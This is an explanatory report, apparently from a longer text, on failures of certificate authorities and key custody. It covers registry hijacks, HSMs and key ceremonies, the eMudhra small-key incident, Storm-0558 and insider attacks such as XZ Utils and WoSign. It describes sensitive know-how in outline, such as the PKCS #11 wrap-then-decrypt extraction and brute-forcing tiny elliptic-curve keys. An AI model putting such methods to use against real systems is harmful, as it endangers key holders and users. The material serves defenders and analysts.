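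A shorter maximum lifetime would have helped. Under the 47-day limit, even a certificate issued on 31 May would have expired by 17 July. Let's Encrypt already uses a lifetime of about six days for certificates that cover numerical addresses. But a CA that keeps making the same mistake can replace each false certificate as it expires.

Most people were protected because the root programs for Chrome, Firefox and Safari had earlier decided to leave Fina off their lists. Its certificates could deceive only Edge and other software that uses Microsoft's list. Microsoft had accepted Fina although the CA had only about 200 unexpired certificates, a tiny fraction of the total. Hurst's Observatory data indicate that Microsoft also did little to supervise CAs. Its list was the largest, with 346 roots, but the company had no recorded comments on how CAs should handle any of the 1,690 incidents.

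### The registry hijacks of September 2026

The attackers compromised the domain endings of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as) and changed the official DNS records of domains under them. They then applied for certificates. Because they controlled the domains, they could pass the CAs' tests of control even if the CAs were careful. Google said it had no reason to believe that the CAs had done anything wrong.

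The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) identifies 12 of the certificates in the CT logs. They covered seven Google and YouTube domains, including google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as. Let's Encrypt issued 11 of them and ZeroSSL issued one. *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* reports the same seven domains from Domain Brief's own search. The news site iTnews compared the logs with Chrome's blocklist and counted 32 certificates, including one for another large technology company. According to CircleID, nobody has reproduced that figure. Google has confirmed that the attacks also affected well-known brands and widely used online services, but has not named them.

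The attackers attacked .gh on 22 September, .sl on 25 September and .as on 27 September, and obtained most of the certificates for each domain ending within about 90 minutes. Google did not say how the attackers had compromised the endings or whether they used the certificates to impersonate anyone.

Control of the DNS gave the attackers both the certificates they needed to impersonate sites and a way to divert visitors. The attacker in Iran in 2011 had needed a separate way to divert victims. In September 2026, the DNS records used to obtain certificates from the CAs could also send visitors to the attackers' machines. The damage was limited to the domain endings whose DNS they controlled, since a certificate for google.sl, for example, cannot be used to impersonate google.com.

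Attackers had already used this method on individual organisations. The hijacks of the Lebanese and Egyptian ministries were part of a campaign that, according to Krebs on Security, compromised DNS infrastructure serving more than 50 companies and government agencies in late 2018, mostly in the Middle East. The US Department of Homeland Security issued an emergency warning in 2019. *Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking* later searched four years of CT logs, DNS data and internet scans for similar cases that victims might have missed. An attacker who takes over a registry does not need to break into each organisation separately.

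None of the main checks on CAs would have prevented the certificates from being issued. Testing from several locations would have returned the attackers' records every time. The attackers could also delete a CAA record or replace it with one that named their chosen CA. All seven Google domains had a strict CAA record on 7 October, but that does not show whether they had one before the attacks. The threat of distrust has no effect when the CAs have followed the rules.

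DNSSEC, a system for digitally signing DNS records, is a more plausible defence. Ghana's top-level domain still lacked it at the end of October 2026, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana*. DNSSEC helps against someone who forges DNS answers on their way to the CA. But a registry also vouches for the keys of the domains beneath it, so an attacker with enough control of its systems could get the false records signed by misusing the registry's keys in place.

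CT revealed the attack too slowly to interrupt it. The CAs revoked the two .gh certificates and ZeroSSL's certificate for google.com.sl on 26 September. The other nine, all from Let's Encrypt, remained valid until 1 October, and the slowest revocations came almost a week after the certificates first appeared in the logs. Someone had apparently recognised the .gh certificates as false by 26 September, yet Let's Encrypt's automated system issued the first certificate for google.as about a day later. The applicants could pass each CA's test, and nothing linked the attack on one domain ending to the attack on the next.

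Chrome's blocklist and the revocations then limited the damage. Google also searched the logs for other victims, blocked the certificates it found and contacted the owners where it could. It warned that it might have missed some domains and that Chrome's blocks do not reliably protect people who use other software, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates*. It advised owners to monitor all their domains, including the unused ones that companies often register in many countries to protect a brand.

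CAA becomes useful once the owner has regained control of the DNS. A CA may still hold the result of the test that the attackers passed, and could use that result to issue them another certificate unless the owner adds a strict CAA record. An owner in Sierra Leone who did not add one could face a new false certificate as late as March 2027, from any CA that reuses test results for as long as the rules allow.

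Only a check that did not depend on the DNS, such as the one in Chrome that exposed DigiNotar's Google certificate, could have blocked the certificates from the start. A browser maker can specify the right CAs for its own domains and a few other important ones, but it cannot know in advance which CA each of the web's millions of sites will use. For all other sites, the CA's test depends on the answers it gets from the DNS, which the people who run the registry can change.

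## Hardware security modules and key ceremonies

Checking what a CA signs does little good if outsiders can get its signing key. CAs therefore generate their most important keys inside hardware security modules (HSMs) at key ceremonies, where staff follow a script in front of witnesses. The Indian CA eMudhra used an HSM and held a ceremony on 30 April 2025, but eight of the private keys it put into service that day were numbers below 256. Nobody reported the mistake for nearly 18 months.

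### How an HSM makes and uses a key

An HSM is a small computer in a hardened case, sold as a plug-in card or a network appliance. To generate a key, it samples a source of physical noise, such as tiny irregularities in an electronic oscillator, and uses the result to seed a random number generator. One of the generated numbers becomes the private key. The HSM computes the public key from it, then gives the surrounding software the public key and a label for the private one.

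To sign a certificate, the CA's software computes a short hash of the certificate's contents and typically sends only that hash to the HSM, along with the label of the key to use. The HSM returns a signature, and the private key stays inside the HSM.

Owners can mark a key as non-exportable, which makes the HSM reject any command to release it. But an HSM can fail or be destroyed in a fire, so a CA needs backups. The HSM makes one by encrypting the private key under another key, a step called wrapping. A second HSM with the same wrapping key can then decrypt the backup. If all goes well, the unencrypted private key exists only inside the two devices.

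People unlock an HSM with smartcards and PINs. For important operations, the owner can require several cards, such as three of a set of seven, so that one dishonest or careless employee cannot perform them alone. If sensors in the case detect an attempt to open or drill it, the device erases its keys.

Laboratories test HSMs against FIPS 140-3, a standard of the US government that has four levels:

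| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms, in ordinary commercial hardware |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, and a login for each role |
| 3 | A strong case, erasure of the keys if someone opens it, and a login for each individual |
| 4 | Tamper detection around the whole device, protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, and a login with more than one factor |

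The CA/Browser Forum's rules require CAs to keep their signing keys in devices certified to at least Level 3 or an equivalent.

### Commands an HSM should not have obeyed

An HSM cannot check whether a request is legitimate, so DigiNotar's active keys were open to misuse. If the HSM receives only a hash, it cannot even read the name in the certificate. Unmitigated Risk's *HSMs Largely Protect Keys from Theft Rather Than Abuse* points out that companies often copy HSM credentials onto their servers automatically, keep them in ordinary software vaults and seldom change them. An intruder who finds these credentials can use the key without defeating the hardware.

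A series of permitted commands can also extract a key. In 2003 Jolyon Clulow described several such attacks on PKCS #11, the standard set of commands for HSMs and similar devices. In the simplest, the owner has allowed one key both to wrap (encrypt) other keys and to decrypt messages. An attacker asks the device to wrap the target key with it, then submits the result as if it were an ordinary encrypted message. The device decrypts it and returns the target key in readable form. *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro et al., 2010) tested 17 commercial tokens that used these commands. Nine were vulnerable, and the other eight were safe mainly because they offered so few functions.

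HSMs run software, which can have bugs. Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune, who worked for the cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, demonstrated this in *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019). They bought an HSM from a large manufacturer they did not name and used its development kit to load their own diagnostic tools onto it. They used these tools to find memory errors in the code that processed incoming commands. The errors let them run their own program on the HSM from the connected computer, without logging in, and copy out all of its secrets. A separate flaw in how the HSM checked updates let them install altered firmware that would survive later updates. They reported the flaws privately, and the manufacturer released corrected firmware.

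Certification had not ruled out such flaws, because laboratories test a device against a list of requirements and cannot check every line of code for errors. It also does not guarantee that a device generates secure keys. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues found that security chips from Infineon, many of them certified, had for years generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern that made the private key far easier to compute from the public one. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

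### Splitting a key into shares

A wrapping key that opens every backup also needs protection, so owners usually divide it among several people with a threshold scheme. Any k of the n holders can recover the key, but fewer than k learn nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through one point.

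Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Arithmetic modulo 11 uses only the numbers 0 to 10 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 11. The person setting up the scheme picks a random slope, say 3, which gives the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

The secret is the value at x = 0. The three holders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 = 2, f(3) = 16 = 5

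If the first two holders meet, they can compute the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then go back one step from the first share to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The second and third holders get the same slope from 5 − 2 = 3, and going back two steps from the second share gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is again 7. The first and third shares are two steps apart and differ by 5 − 10 = −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and the secret is 7.

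A single holder learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9; and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the eleven possible secrets. Since the slope was chosen at random, each secret is as likely as it was before the holder saw this point. This is true however much computing power the holder has, unlike in most cryptography.

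For a threshold of k, the line becomes a curve with k − 1 random coefficients, so a five-of-seven scheme uses a polynomial of degree four. Real schemes also use far larger numbers. The scheme is weakest when the shares are reassembled, because the machine that combines them then has the whole secret. With an HSM, the holders insert their cards one after another and the device combines the shares internally. The method cannot stop k holders from colluding.

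### A ceremony for the internet's root key

The best-documented key ceremony protects the root of the DNS. DNSSEC is a chain of signatures that starts at the root, which authenticates the registries' keys. A resolver, the server that looks up addresses for users, checks the chain from a root public key it already trusts. Anyone with the matching private key could forge any link in the chain, but would still have to deliver the forged answers to victims.

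ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the DNS, keeps this private key in HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. The company Verisign uses a separate key to sign the root's records from day to day. About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony where it uses its key to sign Verisign's keys for a coming quarter.

No participant can reach the key alone. The ceremony administrator runs the equipment, and an internal witness records the time of each step. One safe controller opens the safe that contains the HSMs and a laptop. Another opens a second safe, in which locked deposit boxes hold the smartcards that activate the HSMs. The keys to these boxes belong to crypto officers, who are volunteers from the internet community and do not work for ICANN. Each site has seven crypto officers, and three must take part. A separate group of seven holds shares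 of the key that protects the backups, and any five of them could help rebuild the system after a disaster.

The participants follow a script that ICANN publishes beforehand. The crypto officers take their cards out of numbered, tamper-evident bags and compare the numbers with those from the previous ceremony. The administrator starts the laptop, which has no hard disk and no network connection, from a disc whose fingerprint the others can check. Three cards activate the HSM. The administrator loads Verisign's request from a USB stick, and the HSM signs it only after a Verisign representative confirms that the request's hash matches the one Verisign sent. The participants put everything into new bags, note the numbers and lock the safes. ICANN streams the ceremony and publishes the recording and the annotated script, which includes any departures from the original. Outside auditors review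 the whole process.

The HSM can't check where a request came from, so people do this by comparing hashes before the device signs it. The arrangement is slow and can lock out its owners. In February 2020 a safe in El Segundo wouldn't open, and ICANN postponed the ceremony while a locksmith drilled the safe. Two months later the pandemic kept the crypto officers at home. Several sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN staff in tamper-evident bags, so for a time ICANN's employees had everything they needed to activate the HSM, and the cameras and remote observers were the main remaining check. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three.

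ICANN has replaced the root key slowly. The original 2010 key was replaced in October 2018, a year late, because too many resolvers appeared to lack the new key. ICANN generated another key in 2023 but dropped it when the maker of its HSMs left the business. It generated the current replacement, KSK-2024, in April 2024 on another manufacturer's devices, added it to the DNS in January 2025 and scheduled the changeover for 11 October 2026. Before that date, zkSecurity reminded operators that they would cause their own outages if their resolvers lacked the new key. The long notice is reasonable given the damage that a botched key replacement at .de did to a single top-level domain.

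### How eMudhra certified the wrong keys

At a key ceremony in April 2025, eMudhra created keys for intermediate certificates. It planned to export the keys to data centres in the United States and Europe, because some customers required their data to stay in a particular region. The staff approved a change to the normal procedure so that they could rehearse the export during the ceremony.

Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes the company's explanations from Mozilla's public bug tracker. The HSM first generated strong keys. The ceremony script then wrapped each key, unwrapped it and imported it again. This left two objects under the same label for each intermediate. The staff assumed the two were identical, but the re-imported private keys were tiny numbers. The staff prepared the certificate requests from the re-imported keys, and eMudhra signed the requests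 with its root. Sectigo, a larger CA, also received the requests and signed the same public keys with a root of its own, so even more software would accept them.

eMudhra's accounts changed as it investigated. It first wrote that a flaw in the script had created a second, weaker set of keys inside the HSM. Its full incident report of 10 November gives a more troubling description, which *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026) summarises. During the import, the private keys had passed through the memory of a Python program on an ordinary computer, outside the HSM. eMudhra advertises its own HSM-based products with the promise that private keys are "never exposed in software".

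### Counting up to a private key

The weak keys used elliptic-curve cryptography, in which the private key is a whole number d and the public key is a point on a curve. Everyone starts from the same published point, G, and a special kind of addition combines two points into a third. The public key is

Q = d × G

which means G added to itself until there are d copies. A computer can calculate Q from d almost instantly, even when d is enormous, because it can take shortcuts by repeated doubling. Nobody knows a practical way to go back from Q to d. On the curve that eMudhra used, P-384, d should be a random number of up to 384 bits, or about 116 decimal digits. The best known general method of finding it needs around 2¹⁹² steps, far more than all the world's computers could carry out.

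This protection disappears if d is small. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) shows that each of the eight private keys was 47 zero bytes followed by one nonzero byte, so each was a number from 1 to 255. Anyone with the certificate could compute G, then G + G, then G + G + G, and so on, comparing each result with the public key in the certificate. The smallest key, 4, matches on the fourth attempt. Helme recovered all eight (4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237) on a laptop in under a second.

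A properly random private key would be below 256 about once in 2³⁷⁶ attempts, so chance cannot explain even one such key. The certificates still looked normal, because the public key for d = 4 is a valid point on the curve, passes every format check, and has coordinates that look as random as any others. Finding the fault required trying small values of d, which the software that CAs and browsers use did not do.

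In *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, Hanno (2026) describes coming close to finding the key while developing badkeys, a program that scans public keys for known weaknesses. In November 2025 another programmer suggested adding a test for small elliptic-curve keys. Hanno already had a script that produced the keys for values up to 16, and regularly scanned a database containing the certificates of every CA in the system. Adding the script's output to the program's blocklist would have found the key, 4, at the next scan. Hanno instead looked for a more general method, such as one that can search a range of N possible keys in roughly √N steps, and then got busy with other research. Hanno had also overlooked the tests for weak elliptic-curve keys already included in a Google tool first developed around 2022.

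### Discovery and blocking

On Saturday 17 October 2026, a researcher using the name Wayne reported the keys to eMudhra and the four root programs. As proof, Wayne used each private key to sign the sentence "We have a problem here", according to the disclosure site, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Mozilla independently recovered the keys in less than four hours, according to *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?* (shenetworks, 2026). Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates that day. eMudhra revoked them on the 18th, Apple blocked them on the 19th, and Microsoft blocked them on the 20th, the day the news became public. The attack soon required little skill. *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026) reports that an AI agent repeated Helme's work from a single prompt.

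Six of the intermediates could issue website certificates, and two could issue certificates for signing software. Anyone who had noticed the problem since April 2025 could have impersonated any website to software that trusted the six. Up-to-date browsers were reasonably safe, because the CT logs contained no certificates from these intermediates. That is little assurance for programs that neither enforce CT nor check for revocation, including the tools programmers use to download and install software. The logs also do not cover software-signing certificates.

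In its November report, eMudhra said it knew of no misuse, and India's computer emergency team had seen none by 21 October. Both statements are weaker than they sound, because someone who works out a key from a public certificate doesn't leave the traces at eMudhra that a thief copying it from the building might. *4 real?* (2026), from Cloudflare, looked for attempts to exploit the keys in the company's own traffic, where such attempts are more likely to show up.

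Other software took longer to fix. Programming languages, Linux distributions and packaged tools often carry their own lists of trusted roots, and each needed an update. Apple did not fix the command-line tools in macOS until 9 November. The intermediates were due to expire in April 2040, so a device that never receives an update could keep trusting them for over 13 years.

### eMudhra leaves the business

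Mozilla removed the root above the weak intermediates, and Google announced that it would do the same. About 30,800 certificates depended on that root, so this also affected customers whose own certificates were sound. On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the website certificate business. Its shares had fallen 40% in two days. The chairman, V. Srinivasan, blamed rising compliance costs, free competitors and attention on social media. Website certificates brought in only 1% of the company's revenue, according to Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*. They had been a sideline for DigiNotar too, but eMudhra's other businesses survived.

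The same ceremony had produced eight more intermediates with a different type of key, RSA. Their private keys were strong, but the keys had passed through the same Python program, so eMudhra could not show that it had followed its own rules for transferring keys. It revoked all eight intermediates on 7 November. Four had been in use since May and had issued website and software-signing certificates, most recently on 3 November.

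eMudhra gave "cessation of operation" as the reason for these revocations, where it had marked the first eight as compromised. Someone asked on the bug tracker why it had not marked the second batch as compromised too, and by 14 November the company had not answered. The question was fair. There is no evidence that anyone copied the RSA keys, but an HSM is supposed to make such a copy impossible, and eMudhra could no longer offer that assurance.

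Many of the 30,800 certificates had just moved to another eMudhra root, G1, which was now in trouble as well. According to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline*, the source code of Chrome and Firefox set the browsers to reject new certificates under G1 after 16 November. Microsoft planned to remove four eMudhra roots from its Edge browser. InCommon, which supplies certificates to American universities, moved to another CA and gave its members less than a week to replace the affected ones.

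The November report is eMudhra's own account. The company also appointed the accounting firm KPMG as an outside reviewer (webindia123, *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident*, 2026). An independent review matters because the company had already changed its description of the key handling once.

### What the witnesses and auditors missed

Witnesses at a key ceremony confirm that the participants follow the script. At eMudhra the script was wrong, and following it produced the weak keys. The observers could see that the labels on the screen matched, but they could not see the private keys because an HSM is designed to keep them hidden.

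A key that is wrapped and unwrapped correctly keeps the same public key, so a changed public key proves that something has gone wrong. Comparing the two public keys' short fingerprints would have taken a minute and caught all eight failures before the root signed anything. Shenetworks recommends that CAs select keys by fingerprint, never by label, and rehearse the script before the ceremony.

Srinivasan's company said that two independent audits had missed the flaw. Industry rules require an auditor to witness the creation of a root key, or to review a video of it, but only recommend this for intermediates that the same company will run. For example, according to the auditor's report that emSign, eMudhra's certificate brand, published on a root ceremony in 2024, the auditors checked that the script followed industry practice and tested the controls over the keys during the ceremony. A review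 of that kind could miss a programming error in an added step, especially if the auditors treated the script as instructions for people and did not examine the code it ran.

The clearest warning came on 29 May 2025, four weeks after the ceremony, when eMudhra published lists of revoked certificates for six of its intermediates with invalid signatures. In its report on Mozilla Bugzilla, the company blamed use of the wrong private key and insufficient checking. eMudhra now says staff had signed the lists with the strong keys, which did not match the public keys in the certificates. They signed the lists again with the weak keys, and the errors stopped. Mozilla closed the case as fixed.

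The invalid signatures proved that eMudhra had two different keys where it believed it had one. Its staff treated the mismatch as a clerical error, and outsiders who read the report had no obvious reason to suspect that the "right" key was the bad one. The mismatch was a sign that eight private keys were effectively public, but it sounded like an administrative fault, one of hundreds that CAs report each year.

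### Microsoft's stolen signing key

Strong keys also need replacing. In 2023 a China-linked hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one of the company's private keys to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

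The key signed access tokens. When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, the company issues a signed token that identifies them, and the mail server accepts the token without asking for a password again. Anyone who has the signing key can make a token for any user. Tokens signed with this key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the mail system's checks let them open company and government department accounts too.

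The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, examined the theft and use of a Microsoft consumer signing key in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. But it replaced these keys by hand, and it stopped replacing them altogether in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage. No automatic alert warned staff that old keys were still valid. The attackers used the key in May 2023, about two years after its planned retirement.

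Neither the board nor Microsoft could establish how the attackers had obtained the key. In September 2023 the company had suggested that the key leaked through a file saved automatically when a system crashed in 2021. It later acknowledged that it had never found such a file containing the key, but did not correct its public explanation until March 2024. The State Department detected the attack only because it paid for more detailed logs and had written its own rule to flag unusual mailbox access. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found that other large cloud companies had safeguards Microsoft lacked, such as replacing keys automatically and keeping them in isolated systems.

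If Microsoft had retired the key on schedule, any copy would have been useless by the time of the attack. The board's findings strongly support replacing keys often, although Microsoft's outage and eMudhra's ceremony show that each replacement is a chance to make a mistake. In September 2024 Microsoft reported that it now used HSMs to generate and store its token-signing keys and replaced the keys automatically. If the key Storm-0558 used had been inside an HSM, the group could probably have misused it only through that device.

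## Insiders, planted employees and purchased custodians

Even when a key never leaves its HSM, some people are authorised to use it. An adversary can pay one of them, get its own person into the job, or take over the organisation. Some employees also steal for themselves. In each case, the custodian's systems treat the access as legitimate.

### John Walker's key lists

In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy chief warrant officer with a struggling bar and too little money, photocopied a secret key list at the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. The list gave the following month's settings for a cipher machine called the KL-47. The next day he drove to the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to spy for pay. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), the KGB's station chief had reason to suspect a trap, but the list's format matched papers the Soviets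 already had from another spy. The station chief gave Walker a few thousand dollars in cash.

The US armed services had always assumed that a captured cipher machine was useless without the key lists, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. In January 1968 North Korea seized the American spy ship Pueblo, which was carrying a KW-7, the cipher machine that US forces used most. Walker began delivering KW-7 key lists that same month.

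Walker made only about two deliveries a year, leaving packages at agreed spots around Washington. He later claimed that most of his key lists had already expired, which few people who have studied the case believe. Even expired lists were valuable, because the ciphers had no forward secrecy, so the Soviets could use them to decrypt radio messages they had already recorded. Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, cites a KGB defector who said that Walker's material let the Soviets decrypt more than a million messages. Smith, a Navy captain, thinks many were months old when they were decrypted and of doubtful tactical use. In his view, the worst damage came from what the Soviet Navy learned from them about its own weaknesses and the next generation of American weapons.

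After Walker retired in 1976, he needed other people's access. He had already recruited Jerry Whitworth, a friend and fellow Navy radioman, and later brought in his own son and brother. The KGB had warned him to tell his family nothing, and it objected when he took on a new agent. His wife, Barbara, had found a bag of classified documents within a year of his visit to the embassy. In November 1984, long after their divorce, she reported him to the FBI. The agent who interviewed her noted that she had been drinking and recommended no follow-up. A month later a supervisor found the report during a routine check of inactive files, and in May 1985 the FBI arrested Walker.

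In more than 17 years the Navy had never seriously suspected its ciphers, though Soviet ships kept appearing where they could watch its exercises and weapons tests. Investigators usually blamed careless talk. Smith compares them with the German navy in the Second World War, which never accepted that the British were reading its Enigma messages. The National Security Agency, which was responsible for the American ciphers, may have been reluctant to doubt them, and replacing them across the fleet would have been enormously expensive. Smith adds that Walker and Whitworth would have passed any changes to Moscow.

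### A printed master key

In December 2018, employees of Postbank, the banking division of South Africa's post office, printed the bank's master key on paper at its old data centre in Pretoria and stole it, according to FinTech Futures' *Postbank replaces 12m cards after employees steal master key*. The key was a 36-digit code. Every account of the theft relies on internal reports that South Africa's Sunday Times obtained.

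Between March and December 2019 the thieves made more than 25,000 fraudulent transactions. Most involved the cards of people receiving social benefits, according to Security Boulevard's *Copied master key forces South African bank to replace 12 million cards* (2020). Finextra puts the loss at more than $3.2 million, or about $130 per transaction.

Postbank had generated all its cards with the stolen key, so it could not simply switch to a new key and had to replace 12 million cards. Schneier (2020), in *Bank Card "Master Key" Stolen*, puts the cost at about one billion rand ($58 million), which is less than $5 per card but about 18 times what the thieves took. South Africa's central bank gave Postbank 18 months to replace the cards, and until it finished, anyone with a copy of the key remained a threat.

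### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customers' data, including names, phone numbers, account histories and images of identity documents. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), the agents did not hand over any private keys, passwords or funds. SecurityInfoWatch's *Coinbase Reveals Insider Bribery Scheme Led to Data Breach, Potential $400M Cost* reports that the agents worked for outside contractors and that the theft affected fewer than 1% of the exchange's monthly customers.

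The agents had no keys to sell, but the attackers used the stolen details to pose as Coinbase staff and tricked some customers into sending them money from their own accounts. On 11 May they demanded a $20 million ransom. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the attackers' arrest and conviction. It promised to reimburse the customers, and Fortune (2025) reported that the incident could cost $180 million to $400 million. In December the company's chief executive said that a former agent was under arrest in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025).

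Support agents are probably easier to bribe than the engineers who manage an exchange's keys, because there are far more agents, often employed through contractors, and each has less to lose. Limiting the damage therefore requires restricting what each agent can look up, as well as protecting the keys.

### Workers hired under false names

North Korea routinely places its own people inside foreign companies. A worker applies for a remote programming job under a stolen identity. When the employer sends out a laptop, a helper in the United States plugs it in at home and installs remote-access software. The worker then logs in from abroad, but the connection appears to the employer to come from the helper's address. Some helpers host many of these laptops in "laptop farms".

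In April 2026, two US nationals were sentenced to prison for facilitating a fraudulent remote IT worker scheme. Their operation placed workers at more than 100 US companies, used at least 80 stolen identities and earned more than $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. An announcement in November 2025 covered more than 136 companies and $2.2 million, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Both sets of figures cover only particular defendants, so neither is a national total. The averages of roughly $50,000 and $16,000 per company suggest that most of the workers collected wages rather than stealing from their employers.

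Workers who got jobs at a blockchain company in Atlanta stole virtual currency worth more than $900,000, according to the Justice Department. Others copied their employers' source code and threatened to release it unless they were paid, SecurityWeek reported. Such access can last for years. One helper placed at least three workers between June 2020 and August 2024, using his own company to supply them as "certified" staff, according to the Justice Department.

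The victim pays a planted employee's salary, so the attacker doesn't have to fund a bribe. SecurityWeek describes an indictment alleging that each North Korean worker had to earn at least $10,000 a month, with competitions to reward those who brought in the most. North Korea has to supply people who can pass an interview and do the job well enough to keep it, as well as helpers to look after the laptops.

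### The persona that took over XZ Utils

Maintainers of volunteer software projects often know their contributors only by a name and an email address. Lasse Collin had long worked as an unpaid hobby on maintaining XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan gradually took over much of the project. Jia Tan's first contribution, on 29 October 2021, was harmless, and useful work followed.

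From April 2022, complaints appeared on the project's mailing list under other names. "Jigar Kumar" objected that improvements took too long and said nothing would change without a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems. "Dennis Ens" expressed sympathy, then suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Many of the email addresses used appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, so the attacker had probably invented the people behind them.

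The pressure worked, and by the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly. Jia Tan first published a new version in March 2023 and gained control of the project's web page in January 2024.

The attack began on 23 February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first contribution. Jia Tan hid malicious code in files that looked like test data and released version 5.6.0 the next day. On several kinds of Linux, the program that accepts remote logins loads part of XZ Utils. The backdoor let the attacker run any command on such a machine without logging in, which would have given access to keys stored or used there. The script that activated the backdoor was in the downloadable package but not in the public source code, and it did not stand out because packages normally contain some files that the source code lacks.

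A developer then proposed a change to another Linux component that would have disabled the backdoor by cutting the link between XZ Utils and the login program. Testing tools also began to report errors in the new version. Jia Tan released a corrected backdoor on 9 March, and a helper persona returned to urge Debian, a widely used version of Linux, to adopt it.

Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, reported the backdoor privately on 28 March and made it public the next day. He had been investigating slow logins and unexpectedly high processor use, according to TechTarget. The malicious release had been available for 34 days and had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora. Software companies often guard against someone tampering with a release on its way to users, but in this case the attacker was the person authorised to publish it, as Feross Aboukhadijeh of the security company Socket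 told Duo.

### WoSign's secret purchase

Someone who buys a CA gets its place on browsers' lists of trusted CAs without having to apply. In November 2015 the Chinese CA WoSign completed its purchase of StartCom, an Israeli competitor. StartCom's 15 shareholders transferred their shares to a new British company, which WoSign owned through a new Hong Kong company. Markham (2016), in *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom*, traced the ownership for Mozilla using public records from three jurisdictions, but gives no price. WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, had become StartCom's only director.

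The purchase was legal, but Mozilla requires CAs to report any change of ownership. When Mozilla asked in February 2016, Wang wrote that StartCom's legal ownership had not changed. StartCom threatened legal action when a former employee tried to publicise the connection. The two CAs also voted separately on seven ballots of the CA/Browser Forum, whose rules allow related companies only one vote. On the day Markham published his findings, Wang replied that the transaction was not finished. Mozilla then had a Hebrew-speaking lawyer check the Israeli records, which confirmed that the transaction was complete.

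In July 2016 a researcher changed one value in a request to StartCom's new automated service and received a certificate from WoSign, according to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*. The certificate was dated 20 December 2015, just before a ban on new certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated hash function. Mozilla found 62 certificates with that date, a Sunday, although WoSign's staff normally issued certificates of this kind on working days. Three of the 62 contained Certificate Transparency (CT) receipts from January 2016, which proved that WoSign had signed them after the ban.

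Google (2016) concluded that WoSign had replaced StartCom's staff, policies and issuing systems with its own, and that managers at both had tried to mislead the browser makers. WoSign's purchase of StartCom had stayed hidden for ten months. Mozilla announced in October 2016 that Firefox would stop accepting new certificates from either CA, and later scheduled the removal of their roots for January 2018. The backdating and other faults would have counted heavily against WoSign anyway, but the purchase meant that StartCom lost the browsers' trust too.

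### TrustCor and its investors

Nobody found a false certificate issued by TrustCor, a small CA registered in Panama. Joel Reardon, a professor at the University of Calgary, came across the company while investigating spyware in Android apps that came from another Panamanian company, Measurement Systems. Reardon (2022), in *concerns about Trustcor*, reported that the two companies had registered a month apart and listed identical officers. Domain records also linked Measurement Systems to the owner of Packet Forensics, which sells equipment for lawful interception. Reardon's colleague Serge Egelman had found the spyware in a test version of a TrustCor email app.

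TrustCor denied any wrongdoing. In *False Claims and Media*, McPherson (2022), the company's vice president, wrote that it had never helped a government or anyone else monitor its customers. She suggested that someone had set up similarly named American companies to attack TrustCor. Ten days later she wrote that the two Panamanian companies had once shared a group of investors, but that TrustCor's staff had not known this until recently and the arrangement had ended in 2021. She said a separate agreement kept shareholders away from the CA. She later blamed the spyware on a contractor who had broken company rules, and said that very few people had installed the test app.

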